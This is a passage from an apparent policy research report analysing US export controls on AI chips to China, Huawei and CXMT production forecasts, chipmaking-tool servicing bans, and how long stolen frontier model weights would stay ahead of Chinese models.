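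All these companies have an interest in how people see the rule. A listed company may stress the danger so that investors will forgive a disappointing year, or play it down so that customers stay. Complaints about a shortage may also help persuade Beijing to admit more foreign chips. It is hard to tell whether these pressures make the forecasts too pessimistic or too optimistic.

### Distillation and other causes

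The larger problem is that American AI companies began to block distillation more effectively at about the same time. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* says the government and the American companies are clamping down together on methods Chinese developers have long relied on. Reuters calls their ability to develop competitive models at much lower cost a key advantage, and distillation is part of how they do it.

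A developer that loses both distillation and rented chips needs more compute for the same model and has less of it. If distillation cuts the compute needed to a third, in line with Epoch AI's guess, losing it makes training take three times as long. Losing a third of the chips makes training take one and a half times as long. Losing both would make it take four and a half times as long, with distillation accounting for most of the delay in this example.

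The real loss is probably smaller, because Chinese developers can learn from other models. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) describes how Moonshot switched to those companies' models after OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out. Still, attributing every delay to a Chinese model in 2027 to the rule on rentals would overstate the rule's effect.

Chip supplies were also tightening for reasons unrelated to rentals, such as Huawei's shortage of memory and Nvidia's halt to H200 shipments. The licence requirement for Malaysia and its neighbours may also reduce smuggling, since much of the smuggled supply passes through those countries. If a Chinese company is short of chips next spring, it may be hard to tell which of these changes caused the shortage.

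### How the effect could be delayed or lost

BIS could approve the rentals. It has promised to review applications case by case, whereas the Federal Register (2026) notice that eased H200 sales to China kept a presumption of refusal for Chinese companies that want to own the same chips abroad. But an existing provider has to obtain its licence within 90 days, not just apply for one, so delays at BIS could force it to choose between dropping its Chinese customers and risking its future supply.

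Chinese companies cannot avoid the rule by renting through foreign subsidiaries, because coverage depends on where the ultimate parent is based. Those subsidiaries cannot freely buy chips either. Exporters have needed a licence to supply them since November 2023, and BIS confirmed in May 2026 that this requirement was still in force, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig.

Independent middlemen are harder to stop. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in a data centre in Johor, according to The Business Times. The rule covers such indirect access only if the party supplying the chips has "knowledge" of it, and this knowledge is harder to prove with each additional company in the chain. The exemption for recommendation systems is also hard to enforce, because an operator may not be able to see what a customer is running on the chips.

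The licence requirement also seems not to cover data centres inside the United States, since a chip that stays in the country is never exported. Chinese companies might therefore rent more computing power there, although American authorities could monitor them more easily and would probably stop such rentals if they grew.

At home, Chinese companies could move more of their inference to Huawei's chips and keep their Nvidia chips for training. Beijing could also let in the H200s waiting in Hong Kong. If there really are 600,000 of them, they could replace nearly three fifths of the rented compute in ChinaTalk's count. The chips would first need power and data-centre space, so this would take at least a few months even if Beijing agreed at once.

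The two governments could also agree to lift the rule in a deal. The rule is interim and open for public comment until 19 January 2027, and Washington has reversed chip controls before, as it did with the H20. This rule's origin may make a reversal easier. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it, and a CFR fellow told Stan that they had never seen a BIS rule written outside BIS. If officials above BIS made the decision, they can presumably reverse it without BIS's agreement. Operators who had not yet found new customers could then restore Chinese access in days. A deal on chip sales would take longer to have any effect because the chips would have to be shipped and installed.

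### What would measure the lag in early 2027

The earliest likely date for a large loss is 17 February 2027, three months after the rule took effect. If operators dropped all their Chinese customers by then, China would have at least 25 percent less compute than expected. If they dropped only half, the rule alone would not cause a shortfall that large on either count.

Rental prices could give one of the first signs of the rule's effect. If Chinese customers lose access, chips outside China should become cheaper to rent and chips inside China more expensive. According to The Business Times, the price of renting Nvidia's B300 outside China fell 7 percent, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 on 24 November. But more than half of that period came before the announcement, and prices could have fallen for many other reasons. A matching rise in China would make the rule a much more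 likely explanation.

Operators' customer lists would be better evidence than prices. Some data-centre companies are publicly traded, and their results for the first quarter of 2027 may show whether American or other tenants have replaced Chinese ones. Electricity use would not show this, because chips draw about the same power whoever rents them. BIS's first action against an operator that ignored the deadline, or the lack of one by summer, would show other operators how seriously to take the threat.

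Analysts can separate the rule's effect from that of the distillation crackdown by looking at how well Chinese companies serve models they have already released, because running a finished model does not require distillation. If several companies that rent heavily abroad raised their prices or limited use in late February, while companies that rent little did not, the most likely cause would be the loss of rented computing.

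Release dates will be a slower and less reliable sign of the rule's effect. GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 could both be late for reasons unrelated to the rule, and a developer can stay on schedule by releasing a smaller model. Tencent's next model may be a better test because Lau linked its training to the rule in advance, but no one can calculate the delay unless Tencent discloses the original schedule.

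## Forecasts of what restricted factories can make

Bans on memory and chipmaking tools, unlike a rule on rented computing, reduce China's compute only by limiting the chips that its factories finish later. How much they reduce it depends on how well the factories cope, so most estimates come from production models, which calculate the number of finished chips from the supply of silicon wafers.

### From wafer to data centre

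The processor and the memory in an AI chip come from different fabs, which work at the same time. In both fabs, machines lay a thin film on a wafer (deposition), print a pattern on it with light (lithography) and etch the pattern into the film. Fuller, a scholar of China's chip industry, calls these the three most critical steps.

HBM needs more work after that. The manufacturer thins the memory wafers, etches vertical channels through them, fills the channels with copper and bonds eight or more dies (single pieces of silicon) on top of one another. One bad layer can ruin the stack. If each of eight layers has a 5 percent chance of ruining it, about a third of the stacks fail.

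| Stage | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Making the processor wafer | 3 to 4 months |
| Making the memory wafer, at the same time | 2 to 3 months |
| Stacking and testing the memory | 1 to 2 months |
| Packaging the processor with its memory, and testing | About 1 month |
| Buying the finished chips and installing them | 6 to 12 months |

These are rough industry figures, and Chinese firms with less practice may be slower. The memory route takes four to six months in total to reach a finished chip. Epoch AI assumes five months from the start of a memory wafer to a finished Huawei Ascend.

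If export controls block delivery of a new chipmaking machine, the rival loses computing power that would have come online 17 to 29 months later. A fab usually needs 6 to 12 months to install a new machine and get it working reliably, then five months to turn wafers into chips. Its customers need another 6 to 12 months to put those chips to use.

### Inside Epoch AI's model of Huawei

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026. It reached this figure by adding up how many chips each source of memory can support. Chinese HBM matters most for later years, and it comes from CXMT, China's largest memory chipmaker, and XMC, a much smaller firm. Epoch AI's model starts with SemiAnalysis's estimates of how many wafers CXMT devotes to HBM.

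| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CXMT's HBM wafers per month, at year's end | 5,000 | 30,000 | 55,000 | 100,000 |
| Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM | – | 75% | 70% | 65% |

Huawei's share of the memory falls because Cambricon, Alibaba and other Chinese chip designers will want more of it. Epoch AI assumes that XMC makes a tenth as much memory as CXMT and sells all of it to Huawei.

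Timing has a large effect on the result. A chip that Huawei finishes in 2026 contains memory from a wafer that CXMT started between August 2025 and July 2026, when it was still making far fewer than 30,000 wafers a month. If capacity grew steadily, CXMT made between 86,000 and 106,000 wafers in those twelve months, depending on how early it began. At 30,000 a month, it would have made 360,000. Epoch AI says its timing assumptions cut the 2026 estimate by a factor of four, which is consistent with these figures.

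The model then converts wafers into chips, forecasting enough Chinese HBM in 2026 for Huawei to make about 240,000 Ascend 950DTs. Each chip uses four HBM stacks, so this would take about 960,000 stacks, or 11 to 13 per wafer. If a wafer holds about 500 memory dies, it could supply around 60 eight-die stacks with no losses, so the model seems to assume that only about a fifth of the dies end up in a finished chip.

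Later reporting supports such a low assumption. Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026) puts CXMT's yield, the share of output that meets specifications, at 20 to 30 percent for HBM3E, a recent type of HBM. SK Hynix gets about 70 percent. If CXMT could match SK Hynix, it would get roughly three times as much memory from the same wafers and machines. Export controls make this harder by keeping some of the best equipment away from CXMT, but its engineers can still learn to improve yields.

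The same reporting casts doubt on the date. In late October, CXMT expected to begin producing small quantities of HBM3E within two months, according to The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips*. At the end of November, Downing still found no Chinese maker producing HBM in volume. With a five-month lag, wafers that CXMT starts in December will be in finished chips around May 2027. CXMT may have made some older HBM before then, but the forecast of 960,000 stacks in 2026 now looks too high.

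The error would not change the 2026 total much. Measured by peak speed, a 950DT equals half an H100, so 240,000 of them come to about 120,000 H100e of the 880,000 that Epoch AI expects from Huawei this year. More than two fifths of that total comes from the 950PR, which needs no HBM, and most of the rest comes from chips with stockpiled foreign HBM.

Epoch AI compares Huawei mainly with Nvidia, which it expects to ship 5.9 million chips worth 23 million H100e in 2026. Huawei makes a quarter as many chips, each with about a seventh of the arithmetic speed, so its output is less than 4 percent of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, the share reaches only 6 percent. China's own stock is a more useful comparison for timing a control. Huawei's 880,000 H100e would add almost a fifth to IFP's estimate of China's compute and almost a third to ChinaTalk's, so Huawei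 alone can keep China's total growing under a complete ban on foreign chips.

### Memory first, then the chips themselves

For now, the supply of memory, not processors, limits how many Ascends Huawei can make. SemiAnalysis estimated that SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The Ascend 950 uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres, and roughly 140 of these fit on a wafer. Even if only a third of them worked, 1.5 million Ascend 950s would need about 64,000 wafers, little more than one month of SMIC's capacity. SMIC also makes phone processors and other chips on the same lines, but it still has plenty of capacity for Ascends.

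Further restrictions on processor tools would therefore do little to reduce the number of Ascends made in the next two years. Restrictions would have to limit memory production, and even then CXMT could work around a ban on new machines for a while. SemiAnalysis's figures imply that HBM will take up less than 9 percent of CXMT's memory wafers at the end of 2026 and 20 percent at the end of 2028. If CXMT could not expand after 2026, it could still reach 100,000 HBM wafers a month by giving HBM 29 percent of its existing capacity. It would then make less ordinary memory for phones and computers. CXMT would still need extra machines for stacking, but export controls don't cover many of the tools for thinning, aligning and bonding wafers, according to a list in Epoch AI's report.

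Epoch AI expects Huawei's output using only Chinese HBM to grow from about 120,000 H100e in 2026 to about 1 million in 2028. At a steady growth rate, it would be around 350,000 in 2027. But in 2026 Huawei is also using stockpiled and smuggled foreign HBM to make chips totaling about 370,000 H100e. If that supply ended and Huawei made as many 950PRs in 2027 as in 2026, its total output would fall by a sixth, to about 730,000 H100e. The December 2024 memory rule would then have taken until its third year to cause a fall in Huawei's output.

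Smugglers could prevent that fall, although memory has become expensive. Stan describes one who exploits the exemption for memory already packaged with a processor. The smuggler's design firm makes processors too weak for any data centre to want, and packaging plants in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia bond Samsung and SK Hynix memory to them. Couriers carry the packages from Hong Kong to the mainland, where workshops melt the solder and lift off the memory. Many memory stacks crack or warp on the way.

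A broker in Shenzhen told The Information that one unit of HBM3E now costs about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year ago. That is $110 to $170 per gigabyte for stacks of 24 to 36 gigabytes. Epoch AI assumed a price of $15 per gigabyte when it estimated smuggled volumes from the unusual revenues of two Samsung distributors. The distributors presumably receive much less than the final price, but if they have also raised their prices, they sold fewer stacks for the same revenue. Epoch AI calls this part of its model highly speculative. It also considers an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles ten times its domestic HBM supply in 2028, for over $40 billion, and still makes only about 11 percent as much compute as Nvidia. At the broker's price, that much HBM would cost several hundred billion dollars.

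The main reason for Huawei's gap with Nvidia changes by 2028. Epoch AI splits the gap into differences in how much usable HBM each company has and how much arithmetic speed it builds per gigabyte.

| Nvidia's advantage over Huawei, with Chinese HBM only | 2026 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Usable HBM | 73 times | 11 times |
| Compute per gigabyte of HBM | 2.7 times | 9 times |
| Total compute produced | About 200 times | About 100 times |

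CXMT's expansion closes much of the memory gap, while Nvidia's newer chips pull further ahead in speed. In the model, memory still limits how many Ascends Huawei can make in 2028, but weak processors are the larger reason those chips provide so little total computing power.

The outlook for running models is better for China. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's chips with Chinese HBM would match about 300,000 H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million in 2028. The 2028 figure is nearly three times the chips' value in H100e. A year's production at that rate could run very many copies of a stolen model.

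Huawei also tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. It plans to ship systems of 8,192 chips this year, while Nvidia's standard rack has 72. Some models run well on such systems, but distant chips have to share connections, and Huawei does not publish measurements of how much speed this loses.

Epoch AI has a much rougher estimate for 2030. If China devoted 600,000 wafers a month to HBM, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026, Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100e that year. That would be under a fifth of what Nvidia may produce in 2028, but more than all the compute IFP expects China to have in 2027. The estimate assumes an optimistic expansion and relies on a chip with no published specifications. Even so, a restriction that holds back Chinese production in 2027 may limit it much less in 2030.

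### Seven years without EUV

The weakness of Huawei's processors stems from the oldest of the tool restrictions, which has kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019. Fortune (2024) attributes this restriction to American rules. It had almost no effect on China at first, because SMIC was only beginning to make 14-nanometre chips, which do not need EUV. (The "nanometre" names are labels for generations of technology, and smaller numbers mean denser chips.) The restriction was visibly limiting SMIC by 2023, about four years later, according to the informal estimate discussed earlier.

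SMIC kept advancing in the meantime with deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which use light of a much longer wavelength. The best of these, immersion machines, put a layer of water between the lens and the wafer to sharpen the image. A single exposure still cannot print lines as close together as EUV can, so the fab splits the pattern into two or more parts and prints them one after another, slightly offset, a method called multipatterning. Three years after the block, The Diplomat (2022) was already reporting significant advances by Chinese chipmakers with this method.

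Multipatterning slows production and reduces the share of chips that work. Each extra exposure takes machine time that could have gone to another wafer, and must line up with the last to within a few nanometres. Small errors add up over dozens of layers. Tom's Hardware's *China bets on DUV as EUV blockade reshapes chipmaking* notes that the processors SMIC made this way for Huawei's phones worked, but at lower volume and efficiency than chips from Taiwan or South Korea.

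As of 2026, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, according to Epoch AI, about half the 224 million of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to increase density by only about 20 percent and thinks TSMC will keep roughly a twofold lead until 2030. The current gap reflects seven years of the EUV block, though other causes, such as TSMC's greater experience, probably account for some of it.

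The restrictions would have been tighter if China had been unable to buy so many DUV machines. About 70 percent of the immersion machines ASML sold in 2024 went to Chinese customers, and Chinese chipmakers spent $38 billion on foreign equipment in a single year, according to a report summarised by TrendForce. The most advanced immersion machines were under a general ban, but the others were off limits only to certain companies, so most Chinese buyers could order them freely.

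Those purchases delay the effect of any later ban on DUV machines, much as the HBM stockpile delayed the effect of the memory rule. Unlike a stack of memory, which a fab can use only once, a lithography machine can work for decades if maintained. SMIC's expected growth from 45,000 advanced wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 80,000 in 2027 probably relies heavily on machines it already has or has ordered. If so, a ban imposed today would hardly slow SMIC before 2028.

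### Withholding parts and repairs

Chipmaking tools need constant maintenance, so ASML and the Japanese toolmaker Tokyo Electron keep staff at their customers' fabs to calibrate machines, replace worn parts and prevent breakdowns. Ending that support could reduce output from machines China already owns, whereas a ban on new machines would only stop output from growing.

American toolmakers may no longer service China's advanced fabs, but ASML and Tokyo Electron still do. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt controls as strict as the American ones, including those on servicing, as ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* explains. If they did not, the United States would impose the controls itself, on the grounds that the foreign machines contain American technology. The bill would also ban exports of all immersion machines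 to China, according to van Gerven's *US bill targets ASML's immersion business in China with expanded export curbs* (2026). A House committee has approved the bill, but it is not law, and the Dutch government formally rejected it in November, as IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports.

There are few detailed estimates of how fast output would fall. ChinaTalk mentions unnamed experts who think all the affected tools would stop working within a year, but it does not give their reasoning. In 2024, when the Dutch government was reportedly about to let ASML's servicing licences expire, Tom's Hardware's *Dutch government to ban ASML from servicing installed wafer tools in China* warned that SMIC might lose its 7- and 5-nanometre production within the following year. SMIC still makes such chips, but this does not refute the warning, because the Netherlands kept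 allowing ASML to service the tools.

The one-year estimate implies a small loss of compute at first. If support ended today and the number of wafers Chinese fabs could process fell steadily to zero over twelve months, finished chips would follow five months behind. Huawei's output would fall by half after 11 months and end after 17. After a year, Huawei would have lost about two months of production at the 2026 rate, or 150,000 H100e, which is less than 2 percent of the compute IFP expects China to have in 2027. After two years, the loss would be 13 months of production, or about 950,000 H100e.

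Most of this loss would come through CXMT. SMIC needs only a small part of its capacity for Ascends and could give them priority on whichever machines still worked. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* predicts that an abrupt end to ASML's deliveries or servicing would reduce production at CXMT and at YMTC, which makes storage chips. It says this would raise memory prices for everyone, including American data centres, when memory is already scarce.

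A complete stop within a year seems unlikely, though. Most of the engineers who service these machines in China are Chinese, and many work for subcontractors. ChinaTalk expects them to stay and do the same job for higher pay. Fabs have also found other sources of parts. Tom's Hardware reports that independent engineers, some of them former lithography specialists, already upgrade the fabs' older DUV machines with wafer stages, sensors and optical elements from dismantled tools or from suppliers in regulatory grey zones.

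The laser in a DUV machine wears out and is one of the harder parts to replace. The usual suppliers are Cymer, which ASML owns, and Gigaphoton of Japan. The bill's wording doesn't make clear whether they could keep delivering. Beijing RSLaser, a Chinese company, might replace them, but nobody seems to know how long a fab could run on such substitutes or how much its yield would fall.

The closest precedent is YMTC. Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC* reports that American toolmakers withdrew their staff and support from the company in October 2022, after it had spent the previous weeks trying to buy every machine and spare part it could. Four years later, Downing describes both YMTC and CXMT as booming. YMTC evidently survived the loss of its American suppliers' engineers, which counts against the idea that a fab stops working within a year of losing support. But this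 was only a partial test, because ASML's non-American staff could still service YMTC's lithography machines, which are the hardest for China to replace.

Fabs would also have time to prepare. The MATCH Act has been public since April 2026, and its 150-day period would begin only after it became law. TrendForce expects Chinese fabs to respond to maintenance limits by stocking spare parts or hiring other maintenance firms. It thinks the limits could still do more lasting damage than bans on new machines, by lowering yields and increasing idle time. A gradual decline in Chinese output over several years is more plausible than a sudden halt, and it would be hard to see from outside.

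### Do controls speed up Chinese production?

Critics argue that restrictions backfire because they give Chinese firms a reason to replace foreign suppliers. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says the rollout of Chinese chips seemed to speed up as American controls tightened, and that more developers are adapting their models to Chinese hardware. CXMT's decision to make HBM3E while discarding most of it also fits this argument. Few customers would pay extra for memory that performs like the previous generation if they could order full-performance HBM3E from SK Hynix.

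The most plausible way for export controls to help Huawei may be through its software. Huawei's programming tools are years behind Nvidia's, partly because they have had fewer demanding users to expose their faults. Epoch AI notes that controls push Chinese laboratories to use Huawei's Ascend chips, and that the laboratories' complaints could help Huawei improve both its software and its next chips. China would do much less of this work if it could buy all the Nvidia chips it wanted.

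*The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, from CSIS, answers with the example of electric cars, where no export controls stopped foreign companies from working with Chinese suppliers. Tesla built a factory in Shanghai, and a Chinese state-run newspaper reported in 2024 that more than 95 percent of its parts came from within China. Chinese suppliers learned to make car parts well with full access to foreign technology. Chinese makers of chipmaking tools have progressed more slowly, which CSIS attributes mainly to the greater complexity of those tools. On this view, selling China more machines would also help it learn to make them.

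The comparison shows that China pursues self-sufficiency with or without controls, but it cannot show how fast Chinese toolmakers would have progressed in an open market. Controls probably speed up some substitution by guaranteeing customers for firms whose products buyers would not otherwise choose. They increase China's total computing power only if the extra domestic production exceeds the lost imports, and so far much of the apparent evidence that it does is misleading. Huawei's output rose fast in 2025, but a teardown of its leading chip found TSMC processors and Korean memory. That output reflected stockpiling and evasion at least as much as progress in Chinese factories.

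China is making small but real progress in chipmaking tools. HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*, citing a report in The Information, says China should make about five immersion DUV machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027. ASML shipped 131 in 2025. The Chinese machines depend on foreign parts, mostly from Japan, and are slower and less reliable than ASML's. Analysts at the bank UBS expect Chinese immersion machines to reach high-volume manufacturing in two to five years but see no workable Chinese alternative to EUV for a decade, according to The Next Web's *UBS says China is unlikely to match ASML's top tool this decade*.

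EUV will take longer because its parts are hard to combine. War on the Rocks says each part must stay extremely precise while the parts around it give off heat and vibration, and the whole machine must stay that precise for months. The critics have a stronger case on etching and deposition, where ChinaTalk considers Chinese tools already at or near the level advanced chips require. A ban on servicing imported machines of these types could let Chinese toolmakers take over the market within a few years.

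### How earlier forecasts have done

One analyst forecast that in 2026 China would acquire compute equivalent to 320,000 of Nvidia's B300 chips, excluding rentals, with a 90 percent range of 150,000 to 600,000. At about 2.5 H100e per B300, the central estimate is about 800,000 H100e. The total was a reasonable guess, but the sources of compute turned out very different from the forecast.

| Source | Forecast for 2026 (H100e) | What later evidence suggests (H100e) |
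|---|---|---|
| H200s imported legally | About 480,000 | 40,000 to 100,000 in the mainland |
| Huawei's Ascends made in China | About 200,000 | Most of Epoch AI's 880,000 |
| Smuggled chips, and Ascends made illegally abroad | About 120,000 | Perhaps 220,000 to 550,000 smuggled |

The smuggling figure assumes that the roughly $11 billion of suspicious trade that Nanos and colleagues found was all in eight-chip AI servers at about $400,000 each. The low end is for chips of the H200's generation, and the high end is for newer ones. The three sources total 1.1 to 1.5 million H100e, in the upper part of the forecast range. The year isn't over, and Huawei's figure is itself a model's estimate.

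If about 600,000 H200s are indeed in Hong Kong, the forecast was nearly right about how many would leave Nvidia's suppliers. It went wrong because the Chinese government did not let them in, which no study of factories could have predicted. The forecast was also right that HBM would limit Huawei's output, but Huawei got around the limit by making half of its chips without HBM.

Forecasts of Huawei's output have tended to be too low. Epoch AI once reported that Huawei had made 200,000 Ascends in 2024 and was aiming for 400,000, but later estimated that it made 800,000 in 2025. Estimates of Chinese HBM, by contrast, seem to expect it too early. Epoch AI thought $20,000 was a reasonable price for the 950DT, but by September Huawei was quoting more than $37,000, which suggests a worse shortage than Epoch AI had assumed.

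These forecasts are most reliable where they rest on physics and machinery. SMIC will almost certainly not match TSMC's density before 2030, and even at the extremes of Epoch AI's intervals, Nvidia would produce more than twenty times as much as an Ascend line that used only Chinese HBM. Forecasts of China's output in a given year are much less reliable. They could easily be off by a factor of two in either direction, which could move the date of a shortfall by a year.

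The memory forecasts will get a better test in 2027. If CXMT began making HBM3E on time, Ascend chips containing it should appear in the second quarter. Huawei has reportedly told some customers that its next flagship, the 960DT, will use mostly Samsung and SK Hynix memory, which suggests that Huawei does not expect to have enough Chinese memory by then.

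## How long stolen weights stay ahead of newer models

A Chinese thief who copied a leading American model on its release day could probably use it for three to seven months before Chinese models caught up. Copying it before release would add roughly the time left until the release date. These estimates are indirect because they are based on the release dates and test scores of rival models, not on an actual theft.

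### Two ways for the advantage to end

Stolen weights stop being useful when a company in the thief's country builds an equally capable model, when someone publishes one, or when the victim's newer model makes the stolen one unimportant. How soon a newer model has that effect depends on what the thief wants. A company selling access to a stolen model has to compete with newer ones right away. A hacking team only needs a model good enough to break into its targets, so a newer model matters to it only if defenders use that model to fix the flaws the team would exploit.

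For a government that mainly wants to keep up with its rival, both end points arrive together if the capability gap stays constant. Suppose China's best models trail America's by seven months and China steals the newest American one. China catches up that day. Three and a half months later, the stolen model is three and a half months behind the best American model and equally far ahead of China's own. After seven months, China's own models match the stolen one, and China is seven months behind again. Over those seven months, the theft halves China's average lag.

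### A simple estimate

The time a thief can use a stolen model before losing the advantage is roughly

months of use = capability gap + months until release − months to get it running

If the gap is seven months and getting the model running takes one month, a thief who copies it three months before its release has 7 + 3 − 1 = 9 months of use. Counted from the theft, the model's useful life is ten months, the first of which is spent on setup. A thief who copies it three months after release has only 7 − 3 − 1 = 3 months of use.

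Developers sometimes hold a model back for safety reasons, which lengthens the time that stolen weights stay ahead. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but gave it only to selected organisations. According to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, the company considered the model so dangerous that it started a programme costing over $100 million to secure critical software. Mythos 5, a successor that did modestly better on hacking tests, followed in June. Anyone who copied Mythos Preview in April would have gained about two months on top of the usual gap.

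How long a thief needs to get stolen weights running depends on what else they took. DeepSeek published the weights of its V4 Pro model on 24 April 2026, and by 1 May a US government agency had installed the model on its own cloud servers, tested it and published the results. A thief who also has the developer's code might be nearly as quick. A thief who has only the weights would need engineers to work out the model's architecture, and one informal guess is that this would take between many person-months and millions of person-years.

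Sella Nevo, who directs the Meselson Center at RAND, said in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that thieves cannot always infer the exact architecture from the weights, but that this is a small problem compared with producing the weights themselves. Dave Banerjee, in his post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, thinks anyone able to steal the weights has probably stolen many of the developer's algorithmic secrets too. It is therefore reasonable to assume that a capable state would need one month to set up the stolen model, though a thief without the code could take so long that the model's whole advantage is lost.

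The formula may overstate the advantage because it uses gaps between public releases, whereas a government could ask a domestic company for its newest model before the public gets it.

### Measuring the capability gap

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. To measure how far Chinese models lag behind American ones, its researchers took the best Chinese model's score on each day since 2023 and calculated how much time had passed since the leading American model last scored no higher. In a later analysis, Epoch AI applied a similar method to open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

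The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), adapted a method from school testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and chooses the values so that the formula

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

fits the results as closely as possible. CAISI then compares the model's ability with that of earlier American models. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro this way in the spring and a Z.AI model in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026).

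The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the gap for hacking alone. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) used 70 short tasks and several cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model has to attack from start to finish. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) tested a newer model on three better-defended ranges.

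| Source | Models compared | Date of data or report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models | May 2026 | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American models | July 2026 | 6 months overall, 4 on hacking |
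| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with closed models, hacking only | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5, hacking only | December 2026 | 4 to 5 months |

The last row gives a range because Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, four months after Mythos 5, but didn't publish its weights until November. A Chinese government agency could presumably have used the model in October, but a thief elsewhere who wanted a private copy would have had to wait until November.

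### Why the figures differ

Epoch AI's averages are shorter than the time a particular stolen model would have stayed ahead. On its index, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 passed it with 151.6 in April 2026. Someone who stole GPT-5 on its release day would have been ahead of Chinese models for more than eight months. But no leading American model scored above 151.6 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025. Measured from that release, Kimi K2.6 was only five months behind when it came out.

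Rivals took 14 months from release to match GPT-4 and about nine months to match o3, OpenAI's leading reasoning model of April 2025. This wait is the better measure for stolen weights because it follows a single model until a rival matches it.

The estimated lead also depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models take four months to catch up with closed ones, but it counts a model as having caught up unless the older closed model is significantly better, given the uncertainty in the scores. If the open model has to score higher, the gap grows to six months. The open models trailed by eight points on average, about as much as OpenAI gained between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which it released more than eight months apart. A thief would probably keep using a stolen model until the alternative was clearly as good, so six months is a better figure here than four.

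Public tests can make the gap look smaller than it is. DeepSeek's own results put V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old, while CAISI found it closer to the eight-month-old GPT-5. V4 Pro scored 97 percent on one public maths test and Opus 4.6 scored 92, but nearly all recent models do well on such tests. CAISI also used PortBench, an unpublished test of rewriting programs in other programming languages, on which V4 Pro scored 44 percent and Opus 4.6 scored 60.

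Developers can tune their models to tests they know, and published questions can end up in the training data. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to compare less well with closed models on private tests than on public ones. GLM-5.2 fits this pattern. Z.AI placed the model's coding ability between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

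CAISI is part of the US government, which has an interest in the outcome. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests the agency probably has a political agenda, and points out that CAISI's data show a widening gap while an independent index from the firm Artificial Analysis shows a steady one. But CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, which limits how far it could have picked them to make DeepSeek look bad. The difference between public and private tests is also a more ordinary explanation for CAISI's higher figure.

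The gap varies by skill too. Kimi K3, the model before K3.1 Pro, did well on standard tests but much worse than the best American models at hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the software that runs code in Chrome, it never gained the ability to run code of its choice, while the best American models did so about 20 times.

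The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a developer that trains on Claude's answers gets few examples of that skill. If this is right, stolen weights would be worth most for skills that American companies block, because rivals cannot learn them from the answers. But GLM-5.2 was closer to the American models on hacking than overall. Kimi K3.1 Pro also matched Mythos 5 on the new ranges only three months after K3's release, so if a lack of hacking examples slowed Moonshot, it did not do so for long.

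The gap between American and Chinese models is uncertain partly because outsiders cannot test some models on either side. American companies do not always release their best models, so the true gap may be larger than the measured one. Chinese companies also withhold some capabilities. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot deliberately reduced the model's ability to write working exploits before publishing its weights. A version with that ability intact might have matched Mythos 5 sooner or outperformed it. AISI says its July tests probably underestimated open-weight models slightly, because its researchers did not try to maximize each model's performance.

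The gap shows no clear trend either. AISI measured it at 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months in July 2026, and says it has broadly held since. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* puts the closed models' lead at about six months and says it has stayed there for several years. A range of four to eight months covers most of the recent measurements. The table applies that range to a theft today by a thief who needs one month to get the model running.

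| When the thief copies the model | Months of use if the gap is 4 months | Months of use if the gap is 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before release | 6 | 10 |
| On release day | 3 | 7 |
| Three months after release | 0 | 4 |

A state would therefore gain much more from lasting access to a company's network than from a single theft, because it could copy each new model before its release. How long any one set of weights stayed useful would then hardly matter, since the state would also have the model that replaced it.

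### What a few months' lead is worth

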